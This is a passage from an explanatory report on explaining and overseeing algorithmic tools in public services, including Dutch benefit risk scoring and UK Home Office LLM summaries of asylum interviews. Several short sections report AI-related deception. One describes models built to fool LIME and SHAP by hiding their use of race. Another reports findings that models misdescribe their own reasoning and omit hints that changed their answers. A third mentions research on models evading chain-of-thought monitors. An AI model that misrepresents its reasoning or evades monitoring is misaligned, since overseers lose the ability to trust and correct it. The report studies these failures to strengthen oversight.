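Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the claimant's values and the rest have average values. The second bracket is the change in the output when input i joins S. The first bracket is the share of all orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. The method starts with average values for every input, switches them to the claimant's values one at a time, and averages each input's effect over every order.

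The three inputs can be added in six different orders. The order does not affect how much each input adds to z, so the Shapley values for z are the 1.35, 0.30 and 1.08 in the table. But how much each input adds to the probability depends heavily on the order. Address changes add about 9 percentage points if they come first and about 24 if they come last, because the logistic curve is steeper near the middle. Averaged over all six orders, address changes add 17 points, self-employment 13 and late reports 4, which together take the risk from 4 to 38 per cent.

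### What would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have produced a different result. Suppose the office flags every claim with a risk above 10 per cent for review. With no address changes, this claimant's z would be −2.3 and the risk about 9 per cent, so the claim would not have been flagged. This explanation is easier to understand than a table of attributions, and it does not require a comparison with an average claimant.

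A risk score usually has more than one counterfactual, though. An employee with one address change and one late report would have a risk of about 7 per cent and would also have avoided review. Someone has to choose which counterfactual to show the case handler, and that choice affects whether the case handler first checks the claimant's addresses or the business accounts.

Both kinds of explanation are based on the recorded inputs, even when those inputs are wrong. Suppose one of the two address changes was only a clerk's correction of a misspelt street name. The score should have been 20 per cent, but the table would still attribute 1.35 to address changes. The case handler can discover the mistake only by opening the address record.

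An input can also be accurate but legally irrelevant to the claim. If self-employed people have the same right to the benefit as anyone else, a case handler cannot refuse the claim because of the 1.08. At most, the figure is a reason to check whether the declared earnings match the accounts.

Counterfactuals are especially easy to misread as claims about causes. "With no address changes the risk would be 9 per cent" sounds as if moving house causes errors in claims, but the weight of 0.9 means only that errors were found more often in the old claims of people who moved. The weight would be the same whether each move changed the rent and gave the claimant another figure to get wrong, or earlier staff checked frequent movers more thoroughly and so found more errors.

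### When explanations disagree

Anyone with a calculator can check the attributions in this small model. For a black-box model, separate software has to estimate them. Two common tools, LIME and SHAP, feed altered versions of a case into the model and measure how the output changes. Other methods, for neural networks, calculate how much a tiny change in each input changes the output.

These methods often give different answers about the same score. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), by Krishna and colleagues, compared six of them. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the median rank correlation between methods that people treat as interchangeable was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 means that two methods rank the inputs in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. LIME and a version of SHAP had a correlation of about 0.9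 on images, but agreed much less on text and on tables, which is the form most benefit records take.

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. If the office compared its claimant with other self-employed people, the attribution for self-employment would fall from 1.08 to zero, although neither the model nor the claimant had changed. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) shows that in neural networks, too, an important input can become irrelevant under another baseline. Related inputs can also cause disagreement. If self-employed people often report late, one method may count only the weight of late reporting itself, while another adds part of the weight of self-employment because late reporting suggests it. *GRANITE* (2026) shows that such links between inputs can produce disagreement even when the model only adds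 the inputs up.

Better software cannot entirely remove disagreement between attribution methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarises a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can have all of a short list of properties that most people would want. The paper recommends treating disagreement as a reason to investigate, starting with whether the methods explain the same output and use the same comparison. A project team can do that, but a case handler who sees one bar chart cannot know that another method would have ordered the bars differently.

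*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that attribution methods agree more often. That would make the display more stable, but two methods can agree and still both misdescribe the model.

A developer can also make the explanations misleading on purpose. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues built models that used race to score real people but used harmless inputs to score the artificial records that LIME and SHAP create to probe a model. The explanations then pointed to the harmless inputs. An authority that cannot inspect a vendor's model should therefore not treat the vendor's explanations as independent evidence about the model.

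### Models that people can read directly

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the American computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that authorities should avoid this problem by basing important decisions on models that people can read. An explanation that matched a black box in every case, she reasons, would be as complicated as the black box itself. Any simpler explanation is therefore wrong in some cases, and its reader cannot tell which.

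Rudin argues that for tables of meaningful facts, readable models are often about as accurate as opaque ones, contrary to the usual objection. Her best-known example is a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences, which predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use. Her argument is weaker for photographs and free text, where neural networks have a clear advantage, and a short list of rules could not, for example, detect swimming pools in photographs as the French system does.

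A second objection is that people may read a model and still miss its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), using models that predicted apartment prices. Participants who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at working out what it would predict, but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake. This result is a reason not to rely on readability alone, though it does not justify preferring a black box. A model that scores benefit claims uses mainly tabular data, so an authority that buys a black box for this purpose should at least be able to show that a readable model performed worse on the authority's own claims.

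### The Dutch childcare-benefit model

A readable model does not help a case handler who never sees it, as happened in the Netherlands. A division of the Dutch tax authority paid parents childcare benefit as a monthly advance. From April 2013 to November 2019, it ran a risk classification model on new applications and changes before each month's payment. The model scored each one between 0 and 1 for risk of error, and case handlers reviewed those with the highest scores.

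Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls the model a black box because its users could not see what a score was based on. The formula was fairly easy to read. In 2020 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection regulator, which obtained eight of the model's scorecards, found that training the model produced a scorecard with points for each of several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare. But the case handlers could not see which indicators had raised a score, and they did not know the score either, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a junior minister's letter to parliament.

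The case handlers knew only that a claim needed checking, so they compared it with the legal requirements and asked for documents if something looked wrong. New applicants sometimes waited months for their first payment. The office could wrongly reduce the benefit if parents did not send the documents or if it failed to record them properly. Amnesty International describes parents who asked which information was wrong or missing and got no answer.

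Withholding the score may help reviewers judge a file more independently, because they have less reason to look for a particular fault if they do not know why the claim was selected. But these case handlers still knew that the claim had been selected for review, and they could not tell that a reason for selecting it was improper.

One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. On the May 2018 scorecard, one answer was worth 8 points and the other −1, and the division's director confirmed that not being Dutch raised the risk. Staff had included the indicator in 2013 partly because of a fraud case involving Bulgarians, and partly because in their experience non-Dutch applicants made more mistakes. A deputy ombudsman questioned it the same year. The division removed it from the childcare model in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors. The regulator later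 ruled that its use was unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other privacy violations in the affair, according to the Dutch tax publisher Nextens.

An attribution would have shown a case handler the points for nationality in a single file, but not the wider pattern. According to the ministry's letter, parents without Dutch nationality, single parents and families with incomes below €20,000 were over-represented among the 1,000 highest scores. Low-income families received the largest benefits, which explains part of the over-representation, but the ministry could not rule out bias. Removing nationality was not enough to solve the problem. A research report published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2024) cites a finding that a second indicator, which combined age and citizen service number, also had a discriminatory effect.

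The model was only one part of the childcare benefits scandal, over which the Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021. The law was so strict that a missing signature could cost a family all the benefit it had received. If the office labelled someone a fraudster and they had to repay more than €3,000, that person was automatically classed as acting deliberately or with gross negligence, and lost the right to pay in instalments. Case handlers with a full list of attributions would still have had to apply those rules. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that all three branches of government had been blind to their unjust treatment of citizens (House of Representatives, *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*).

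In September 2021 the benefits division began piloting a replacement on 500 housing-benefit applications. It selected applications that met at least one plain indicator, such as a rent that changed three times in quick succession. The indicators had no variable weights, and the case handler knew the reason for the selection and told the applicant. The case handler therefore has something specific to check, such as whether the applicant knew which rent figure to enter.

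### How often a flag is right

Even a complete and correct list of reasons leaves out how often the tool is wrong. Suppose the benefits office tests its model on 10,000 claims, and staff check all of them and find errors in 400.

| | Claim has an error | Claim is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 960 | 1,260 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 8,640 | 8,740 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

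The tool finds 300 of the 400 errors, or 75 per cent, and wrongly flags 960 of the 9,600 correct claims, or 10 per cent. Only 300 of the 1,260 flagged claims, about 24 per cent, therefore contain errors, and a case handler who assumes a flagged claim is wrong will be mistaken about three times in four. This happens because correct claims outnumber wrong ones by 24 to 1, so even a small share of them makes up most of the flags.

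The overall accuracy figure is even less useful. The tool classifies 8,940 of the 10,000 claims correctly, or 89 per cent, but a tool that never flagged anything would be right for 96 per cent. A flag is also less likely to be right in an office where fewer claims contain errors. If only 1 per cent of the 10,000 claims contained errors and the tool's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, it would flag 75 wrong claims and 990 correct ones, so about 7 per cent of its flags would be right.

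An average can also hide large differences between groups. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 claimants live in temporary accommodation and move often because the council rehouses them. The tool flags 500 of their claims, and 50 of those contain errors. A flag is right one time in ten for this group and about one time in three for everyone else (250 of 760). The attributions look equally convincing for both groups because "two address changes" raises the score by the same amount regardless of who moved or why.

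To work out these rates, an authority has to check some claims that the tool did not flag. Otherwise it never learns about the 100 errors that the tool missed. Retraining the model only on claims it selected adds little information about the people it has been missing. The Dutch division fed selected cases back into its model, though it also reviewed some applications chosen at random.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

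Few experiments have tested explanations on public employees. *‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) reports one in which 124 Dutch police officers read short scenarios about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. A mock AI system recommended one of two places where the officer could wait for the fleeing suspects. Some officers saw a recommendation that matched police experience, and others saw one that contradicted it. In half of the conditions, the system also gave an explanation, for example that robbers often escape by motorway.

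The explanations had no significant effect on the officers' trust in the advice, which they rated from 1 to 7. If explanations made no difference, an overall difference at least as large as the one observed would still arise by chance about a third of the time (p = 0.328). Trust depended more on whether the advice matched the officers' professional judgment. When it did, average trust was 5.26 without an explanation and 5.25 with one. When it didn't, the averages were 4.73 and 4.98.

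These results do not show that explanations are useless. A larger experiment might have detected a small effect, and officers probably learned little from being told that robbers use motorways. More importantly, the experiment measured trust and whether officers followed the advice, and its scenarios had no correct answer. A useful explanation should raise trust in good advice and lower it in bad advice, and these effects could cancel out in an average. Explanations can also do harm. Selten and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which explanations persuaded people to follow incorrect recommendations.

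*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) evaluated a prototype that recommends changes to nurses' shifts. Participants liked the explanations, and some said the explanations made them readier to act on the advice. But the explanations did not significantly change how often participants accepted recommendations or how confident they felt. Eye tracking showed that participants looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan. A benefits case handler who did the same would give the risk score's attributions time that should go to the claimant's file.

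More encouragingly, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found that a different kind of explanation, information about the AI's bias, made people's decisions fairer. In the experiment, 48 people recruited online decided parole cases alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus the bias information. The experiment had a benchmark for correct decisions, which the police experiment lacked. However, its participants were not parole officials, whereas the police experiment tested professionals, and a random number generator produced the bias figures. The results suggest that people can use a warning about bias, but an authority would first have to measure its tool's real bias.

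### What to show with the score

Since attributions alone have done so little in these experiments, a case handler's screen should also make it easier to check the claim. For the self-employed claimant with a score of 38 per cent, it could show:

- the purpose of the tool, which is to choose claims for checking, and a reminder that a high score is no ground for refusal
- the two address changes, the late report and the self-employment, with the date and source of each record
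- how often flags are right, about 24 times in 100 overall but only 10 in 100 for people in temporary accommodation
- known gaps, such as claimants with less than a year of records, on whom nobody has tested the tool
- what the tool has not seen in this file, such as letters from the landlord and notes of telephone calls.

If the office adds attributions, it should name the comparison group, because a different group would give different numbers. The error rates and known gaps have to come from the authority's testing, since no case handler could work them out from individual files. The case handler can check the rest. For this claimant, they would first open the two address changes and find that one is a corrected street name.

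## Case summaries written by language models

A language model's summary changes what the case handler reads, whereas a risk score leaves the file unchanged, and a handler who doubts the score can still read the evidence. The UK Home Office uses two summarising tools in asylum cases. One summarises the transcript of the claimant's interview, and the other searches the department's notes on conditions in other countries and summarises what it finds. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 investigation by Open Rights Group, reports that both tools run on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. Open Rights Group is a British digital rights organisation that campaigns against AI in immigration decisions.

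### How a transcript becomes a summary

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It receives a prompt containing an instruction, such as "Summarise the reasons for the claim", followed by the transcript. It then calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, several hundred times for a one-page summary. Each calculation uses all the text so far, including the transcript, but no step looks up a fact or compares a finished sentence with the transcript.

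Suppose a claimant says in answer to question 41 that police held him for two nights in March, and in answer to question 87 that they held him again for a week in October. After the words "The claimant says that police", the model might give "detained" a probability of 70 per cent and "questioned" 10 per cent. Either word makes a fluent sentence, but "questioned" describes something much milder. The summary could also omit the October detention, or invent a fact, for example that the man belonged to an opposition party when he had only driven a friend to its meetings.

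Any of these errors could affect the decision. Under the Nationality and Borders Act 2022, the case handler first decides whether the claimant probably has a characteristic, such as a political opinion, that could lead to persecution, and whether he does fear it. The case handler then decides whether the claimant is reasonably likely to be persecuted if he returns. When the summary omits the October detention, the police seem to have lost interest in him. The invented party membership could damage his credibility if he later denies it.

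When a risk score prompts a check, staff can compare the score with the result and learn how often the tool is wrong. Summaries have no such result to compare against, and their wrong sentences look the same as their right ones. A case handler can test for an invented or reframed sentence by searching for the passage it is based on. Omissions are harder to find because there is no sentence to test. Only someone who reads the transcript, which the tool is meant to reduce the need for, or who attended the interview can notice what is missing.

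In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (2025), Asgari and colleagues had doctors compare 450 notes generated by a language model with transcripts of the consultations. About 1.5 per cent of the sentences in the notes were invented, and the notes left out about 3.5 per cent of the sentences in the transcripts. If inventions occur independently at a rate of 1.5 per cent per sentence, a 30-sentence summary has about a 36 per cent chance of containing at least one.

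Asylum interviews may be harder to summarise than consultations. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion that Open Rights Group published in March 2026, cites research in which models neglected the middle of long texts, missed what a narrator only implied, and were less accurate about cultures that English-language text seldom describes. An interview transcript can run to 50 pages or more, and much of what matters in it may be implied. Most of the cited research dates from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may do better, but GPT-4o dates from that period.

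### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office tested the summary tool in two eight-week phases between May and October 2024. Sixty case handlers used it in the first phase and 45 in the second, with a comparison group of 15 each time. They logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that the tool saved an average of 23 minutes per transcript review, or 32 per cent. The case handlers reported these times themselves, and the department chose their offices because the offices were available, so the saving may differ elsewhere.

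Critics and ministers have repeated the finding that 23 per cent of users were not fully confident in the summaries. Only 26 people answered the survey, so the figure represents six of them. Eleven, or 42 per cent, felt the summary gave them the right amount of information. The second phase drew only six replies, which the evaluators left out.

The summaries did not show where in the transcript a statement came from. The designers had left out references to keep the pilot technically simple, and some users said the omission reduced the time they saved.

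Specialists read every summary before case handlers could use it, and removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or had information missing. The department later reviewed a sample of the decisions and found that a similar proportion in both groups met its standard, which suggested that the tool neither improved nor harmed their quality. But the case handlers in this comparison had received only summaries that a specialist had approved, so the pilot did not test what happens when a case handler receives a flawed one. Its finding about quality therefore does not apply to live use, where nobody reads every summary first.

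The standard of the comparison group was not especially high either. Tuckett (2026), the UK's borders inspector, reports in *An inspection of asylum casework* that only 54 per cent of sampled decisions were satisfactory in the year to October 2025, although the Home Office calculated 62 per cent. Inspectors also found that case handlers working without help from software had recorded or assessed the relevant facts poorly in some cases. A fair test would therefore count the facts that case handlers miss with and without a summary, but the pilot's evaluators did not publish such a count.

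The policy search tool had its own pilot from October to December 2024, with 50 users and a comparison group of 30. Users saved an average of 37 minutes per case, about 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. They reported that the tool gave enough information and references for 82 per cent of their queries. The only published measure of its accuracy is users' confidence. Of the 39 survey respondents, 79 per cent were confident that the tool represented the country notes accurately and two (5 per cent) were not. Confidence is a poor substitute for checking the answers against the notes, because someone who has not read the notes has little reason to doubt a fluent answer.

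The Home Office's notes are condensed from longer sources, so the tool produces what Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) calls "summaries of summaries". If the Home Office left a detail out of its note about a small religious minority, the tool's answer will not include it either.

### What checks of the live tool found

All asylum case handlers have had the policy search tool since July 2025 and the summary tool since April 2026. Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries from live cases. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports from a freedom of information disclosure that 139 passed and 45 failed. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, a news report on the full investigation, gives the same number of checks and a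 matching failure rate of 22 per cent. Summaries that failed or raised a query went to a second review, which examined 56 and failed 30, about 15 per cent of the original sample.

If the specialists chose the 203 summaries at random, the failure rate at first review across all summaries was probably between 17 and 28 per cent. The range based only on failures from the second review is about 11 to 20 per cent. The Home Office has not shown that the sample was random, and if the specialists picked difficult cases, both ranges are too high.

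The Home Office told a requester in September 2026 that a summary fails if specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or less for consistency, meaning factual agreement with the interview. One of the form's five criteria, relevance, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but Illingworth points out that a low relevance score alone cannot fail a summary. Specialists might call a summary with a serious gap "not useful", but they don't have to, so the failure rate may miss omissions, which are the errors case handlers are least able to see.

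Open Rights Group describes the live rate as significantly higher than the pilot's 9 per cent, but the specialists used different tests, which weakens the comparison. In the pilot they removed summaries for inaccuracy or missing information, while in the live test they assess usefulness and consistency. The tool may have become worse, or the test stricter. Either way, case handlers now receive summaries that the department's own specialists would reject.

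Open Rights Group also calculates that the Home Office checked 0.3 per cent of summaries. The Home Office has not disclosed how many it produced, so the calculation uses an estimate of 70,000 cases over four months. The true share may be somewhat higher, since the summary tool only went live on 27 April. The precision of the estimated failure rate depends almost entirely on the number of summaries checked, so the small share does not make the estimate unreliable. It is a problem for individual claimants, because their summaries almost certainly went to the case handler without a specialist having read them.

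Case handlers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months, according to Illingworth. If even a tenth of the summaries were flawed, case handlers either did not notice or did not report thousands of them. The Home Office cannot tell which, so it still lacks the evidence that the pilot failed to provide.

Less is known about the policy search tool. In April 2026 the minister responsible for asylum, Alex Norris, told Parliament that specialists were still testing it. Electronic Immigration Network reports that his successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that this testing had stopped.

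The Home Office does not tell claimants that it has used either tool in their case, and it has refused to publish the summary tool's prompt. The prompt matters because an instruction to be brief, or to concentrate on the main reason for the claim, could cause omissions in thousands of cases. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), a freedom of information ruling, the ICO also allowed the department to withhold information about the evaluation of the pilots, partly to protect the formulation of policy.

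### The legal opinion and the Home Office's reply

Cloisters' *Home Office use of AI in asylum decisions may be unlawful* announced the March 2026 legal opinion by the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. They start from a rule of asylum law that case handlers must take everything material into account. A case handler who relies on a summary that omits something material may unknowingly break this rule, and a decision that depends on an invented fact may be unlawful because of that error.

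The barristers also apply the *Tameside* duty to inquire, and argue that it is stricter here because a mistake can send someone back to torture. In their view, the Home Office must assess the accuracy of both tools, their effect on decisions, the risk of bias, and whether something simpler would work. They also conclude that fairness entitles claimants to know about the tools and see what the tools wrote about them, and that withholding this is likely unlawful. A campaign group commissioned the opinion, the barristers had only public information, and no court has ruled on it. The fairness argument is probably the easiest to bring to court, since the Home Office accepts that it does not tell claimants about the tools. A challenge over accuracy would depend on testing that the department has mostly not disclosed.

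The Home Office replies that people make the decisions. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, Norris (2026) stated that the tool cannot decide a claim and that case handlers must read all the evidence before they decide. He added that the department's quality checks assess whether the case handler considered every document. These checks cover interviews and decisions, but not the summaries. Open Rights Group objects in its June 2026 briefing, *AI in Asylum Decisions*, that case handlers do not have to verify a summary against its source. Both statements can be true, because someone can read a whole transcript without comparing it with the summary line by line.

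The barristers ask how case handlers can save the promised 23 minutes if they still read everything with care. One possible answer is that the case handler may already know the case from the interview. Most case handlers surveyed by the borders inspector said that their unit always or often used an "interview-decide" model, in which the person who interviewed the claimant also decides the claim. For that person the summary is a reminder, and they may well notice that the October detention is missing. They may also read the transcript faster because they know what to look for.

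This answer works less well when the claim passes to another case handler, which must happen often. Over about a year, 882 asylum case handlers left, an annual rate of 42 per cent. Of the 252 who answered a survey question about managers' priorities, 84 per cent said that managers put quantity first. A case handler who inherits a 50-page transcript therefore has a strong reason to rely on the summary instead of reading the transcript. The summary could then determine which facts enter the decision, even though summarising may look like the kind of preparatory task that the EU AI Act can exempt from its high-risk rules.

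Tuckett wrote only one paragraph about the tools. He said the use of AI in asylum casework was in its infancy, found that the policy search tool varied in effectiveness and reliability, and made no recommendation about either tool. His inspectors had gathered their evidence by December 2025, before the summary tool was fully rolled out. Open Rights Group has asked for a dedicated inspection, and in October 2026 it reported that no independent inspection of the tools had taken place.

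### Evidence from social work

A language model's summary of social care records can mislead even if each of its sentences is defensible. For *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), Rickman took the records of 617 people who received adult social care from an English council. He made a second version of each record that changed only the person's gender, and had language models summarise both. Google's Gemma model described men's needs in stronger terms, using words such as "disabled" and "complex" more often. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference.

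A social worker with one of Gemma's summaries could not have detected this pattern, because it appears only across many pairs. But the test is easy to repeat. The Home Office could change the nationality or sex in old transcripts where these details do not affect the substance of the claim, and compare the summaries. Rickman's results also suggest that an authority cannot rely on tests of one model when it uses another. A supplier's update to the same model could also make earlier tests unreliable.

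Withdrawing an official tool may not stop staff from using AI. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who work with or make policy on AI in UK public services. Some of them said that council staff secretly put sensitive case notes into ChatGPT. The borders inspector found that asylum case handlers had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot inappropriately in interviews and decision letters. Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both of its tools. Suspending them would protect claimants from errors in the official summaries, but some case handlers might turn to tools that nobody checks.

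### Asking the model for its reasons

A case handler who suspects a gap might ask the model why it left out the October detention. The model would produce its answer the same way it produced the summary, one likely token after another. The answer might be that the March detention was more important to the claim. That could be a good reason to leave out the October detention, but the answer is not a record of what caused the omission.

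Anthropic's paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) compared how the company's model Claude adds 36 and 59 with the model's own explanation. One part of the network estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, Claude instead described carrying the one, as taught in school.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They asked the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39 per cent.

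A model's written reasoning is more informative when a task is too hard to do without it. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), by Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, found that models had difficulty hiding what they were doing on such tasks. But a model can summarise an interview without writing out any steps, and the reasoning in an explanation it gives afterwards may have played no part in producing the summary. A case handler can reasonably ask the model where the transcript mentions a detention, because they can check the answer. They should not include the model's account of its own choices in a statement of reasons.

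### Ways to catch the errors

Linking each sentence of a summary to the transcript passage it is based on would correct the most obvious weakness of the Home Office's design. If the summary said that police had questioned the man in March, the case handler could open question 41 and see that they had held him for two nights. The model can also link to the wrong passage, but this is easy to notice once someone opens the link, and software can check that quoted words appear in the transcript.

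Links do not show what the summary leaves out. The screen could partly compensate by highlighting every answer in the transcript that the summary does not cite. Question 87 would then stand out. Many of the highlighted answers would be trivial, but the case handler would have less to read closely than the full transcript. A simpler tool would sort the claimant's own answers by subject without writing any new text. It could put an answer under the wrong heading, but it could not reframe or invent one.

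Another remedy is for the case handler to read the transcript before seeing the summary. They would then form their own view of the claim, and could use the summary to refresh their memory when they write the decision some weeks later. This is the best protection for a claim that a new case handler inherits. But it would use up much, perhaps all, of the 23 minutes, and the Home Office would find it hard to enforce because software can record that someone opened a transcript but not that they read it. Where the interviewer also decides the claim, a second full reading adds less.

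If the summary leaves out a detention, the claimant is most likely to notice. The legal opinion recommends showing claimants the summary before the decision, so that they or their advisers can correct it. Their corrections would also give the Home Office ongoing information about omissions, which its marking form does not treat as grounds for failure.

Under this remedy, many claimants would need a translation, some would have to check the summary without a lawyer, and each round of corrections would delay a decision that they may already have waited months for. The Home Office would also have to distinguish corrections to the summary from changes to the claimant's story. If the man writes that police detained him twice, the case handler should check question 87 before treating the second detention as a new allegation. Claimants can already correct the record of their interview, so the Home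 Office could send them the summary at the same time.

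## How case handlers respond to algorithmic advice

Error rates, source links and highlighted passages protect the person affected by a decision only if the case handler acts on them. Laws that leave the decision with the case handler are based on the assumption that the handler will catch the tool's mistakes without rejecting much of its good advice. A formula shows how well the handler has to do both.

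### When review reduces errors

Suppose a tool advises yes or no in each case, and one of the two answers is right. The tool is wrong at rate e. The case handler accepts wrong advice with probability a and rejects right advice with probability r. The share of final decisions that are wrong is then:

final error = e × a + (1 − e) × r

The first term covers the tool's mistakes that the case handler misses, and the second covers the mistakes the case handler adds. If e is 0.10, a is 0.8 and r is 0.05, the final error rate is 0.08 + 0.045, or 12.5 per cent. In 1,000 cases, the tool gets 100 wrong. The case handler corrects 20 of these but wrongly overrides 45 of the 900 that the tool got right, so the office would have made fewer mistakes by always following the tool.

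Review reduces errors only when the case handler corrects more decisions than they spoil, which means that e × (1 − a) must be larger than (1 − e) × r. Someone who catches a fifth of this tool's mistakes must reject no more than about 2 per cent of its correct advice to avoid adding errors overall. Reviewers have to be more careful when the tool is more accurate. A case handler who catches a fifth of the mistakes and rejects 5 per cent of the correct advice would reduce the error rate of a tool that was wrong 30 per cent of the time to 27.5 per cent, but would not change the error rate of one that was wrong 20 per cent of the time.

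The override rate, the share of decisions that depart from the advice, does not show whether review reduces error, though an authority may cite it as proof that its staff think for themselves. In the example, the rate is 6.5 per cent (65 cases in 1,000). The final error rate would be 3.5 per cent if all 65 overrides had corrected mistakes, but 16.5 per cent if they had all rejected good advice. A very low override rate does limit how much error review can have removed, since staff who change 1 per cent of results cannot lower the error rate by more than one percentage point.

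Even a few overrides can matter a great deal to one group. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, showed on a standard machine-learning dataset that a person who may change only a limited share of recommendations can still significantly alter the overall results. If all 65 overrides fell on single parents, for instance, they could undo a policy meant to help that group while hardly changing the office's overall figures.

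The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad and assumes that someone can eventually find out the right answer. Neither assumption holds in child protection, where missing an injured child is far worse than making an unnecessary visit. The formula is still useful for distinguishing automation bias, which raises a, from excessive distrust of the tool, which raises r, because the two need different remedies.

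Case handlers show selective adherence when they follow advice more readily because it fits a stereotype or a prior belief. How often they accept wrong advice and reject correct advice then depends on the affected person. Suppose a tool gives wrong advice in 10 per cent of cases, both for migrants and for everyone else, and case handlers reject 5 per cent of its correct advice in each group. If they accept 90 per cent of the wrong advice about migrants and 60 per cent of the wrong advice about everyone else, 13.5 per cent of decisions about migrants would be wrong, compared with 10.5 per cent of the others.

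### Experiments on trust in advice

Researchers first documented automation bias in fields such as aviation and healthcare. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested whether it also affects public decisions. In three Dutch experiments, participants played members of a school board who had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a personnel officer's written evaluation and a predicted performance score from 1 to 10. Some participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the rest read that consultants had. Everyone read that the scores were 95 per cent accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which to believe.

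Most believed the written evaluation. The last two columns show how many dismissed the teacher with the lowest score:

| Study | Participants | Score from algorithm | Score from consultants |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The citizens treated the two sources about equally, but the civil servants were less willing to follow the algorithm. They took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal, and a third of them mentioned it when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among those who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, the difference in how they treated the two sources was small enough to be due to chance.

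These studies give no sign that people trust software more than experts, but people may still trust it too much. The setting also made it easy to disagree with the score, because the evidence against it was in the same table. A benefits case handler may have to telephone a landlord to find such evidence. Participants also had no other cases waiting and no supervisor. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that deference may grow as officials gain experience with tools that usually work.

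The two later studies also tested selective adherence by giving the lowest-scoring teacher either a Dutch surname or the Moroccan surname El Amrani. Among 792 citizens of Dutch descent, 12.3 per cent dismissed the low-scoring teacher when the name was Moroccan and 8.6 per cent when it was Dutch. This evidence is fairly weak, because the difference is statistically significant only in a test for a difference in the predicted direction (p = 0.042), not in a test for a difference in either direction (p = 0.083). Most of the gap came from participants who received the scores from consultants (12.9 against 6.2 per cent). Among those who received them from the algorithm, the figures were 11.6 and 10.6 per cent. The experiment therefore does not support the fear that software encourages people to act on their prejudices.

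The pattern reversed among the civil servants, who dismissed 5.0 per cent of low-scoring teachers with the Moroccan name and 8.3 per cent of those with a Dutch name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. The officials may also have given answers they considered acceptable, since they belonged to a survey panel with links to the government. We cannot tell from either explanation how they would treat a real teacher with a Moroccan name two years later.

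The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested oversight of a discriminatory tool more directly in an experiment reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). In the experiment, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with an AI's recommendations. They followed a discriminatory AI as readily as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their choices showed less gender bias with the fair AI, though their own biases still had some effect. One likely reason these results differ from those of the Dutch studies is that people can see a contradictory evaluation in a single case, while discrimination often shows up only across many cases.

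### How real teams use a score

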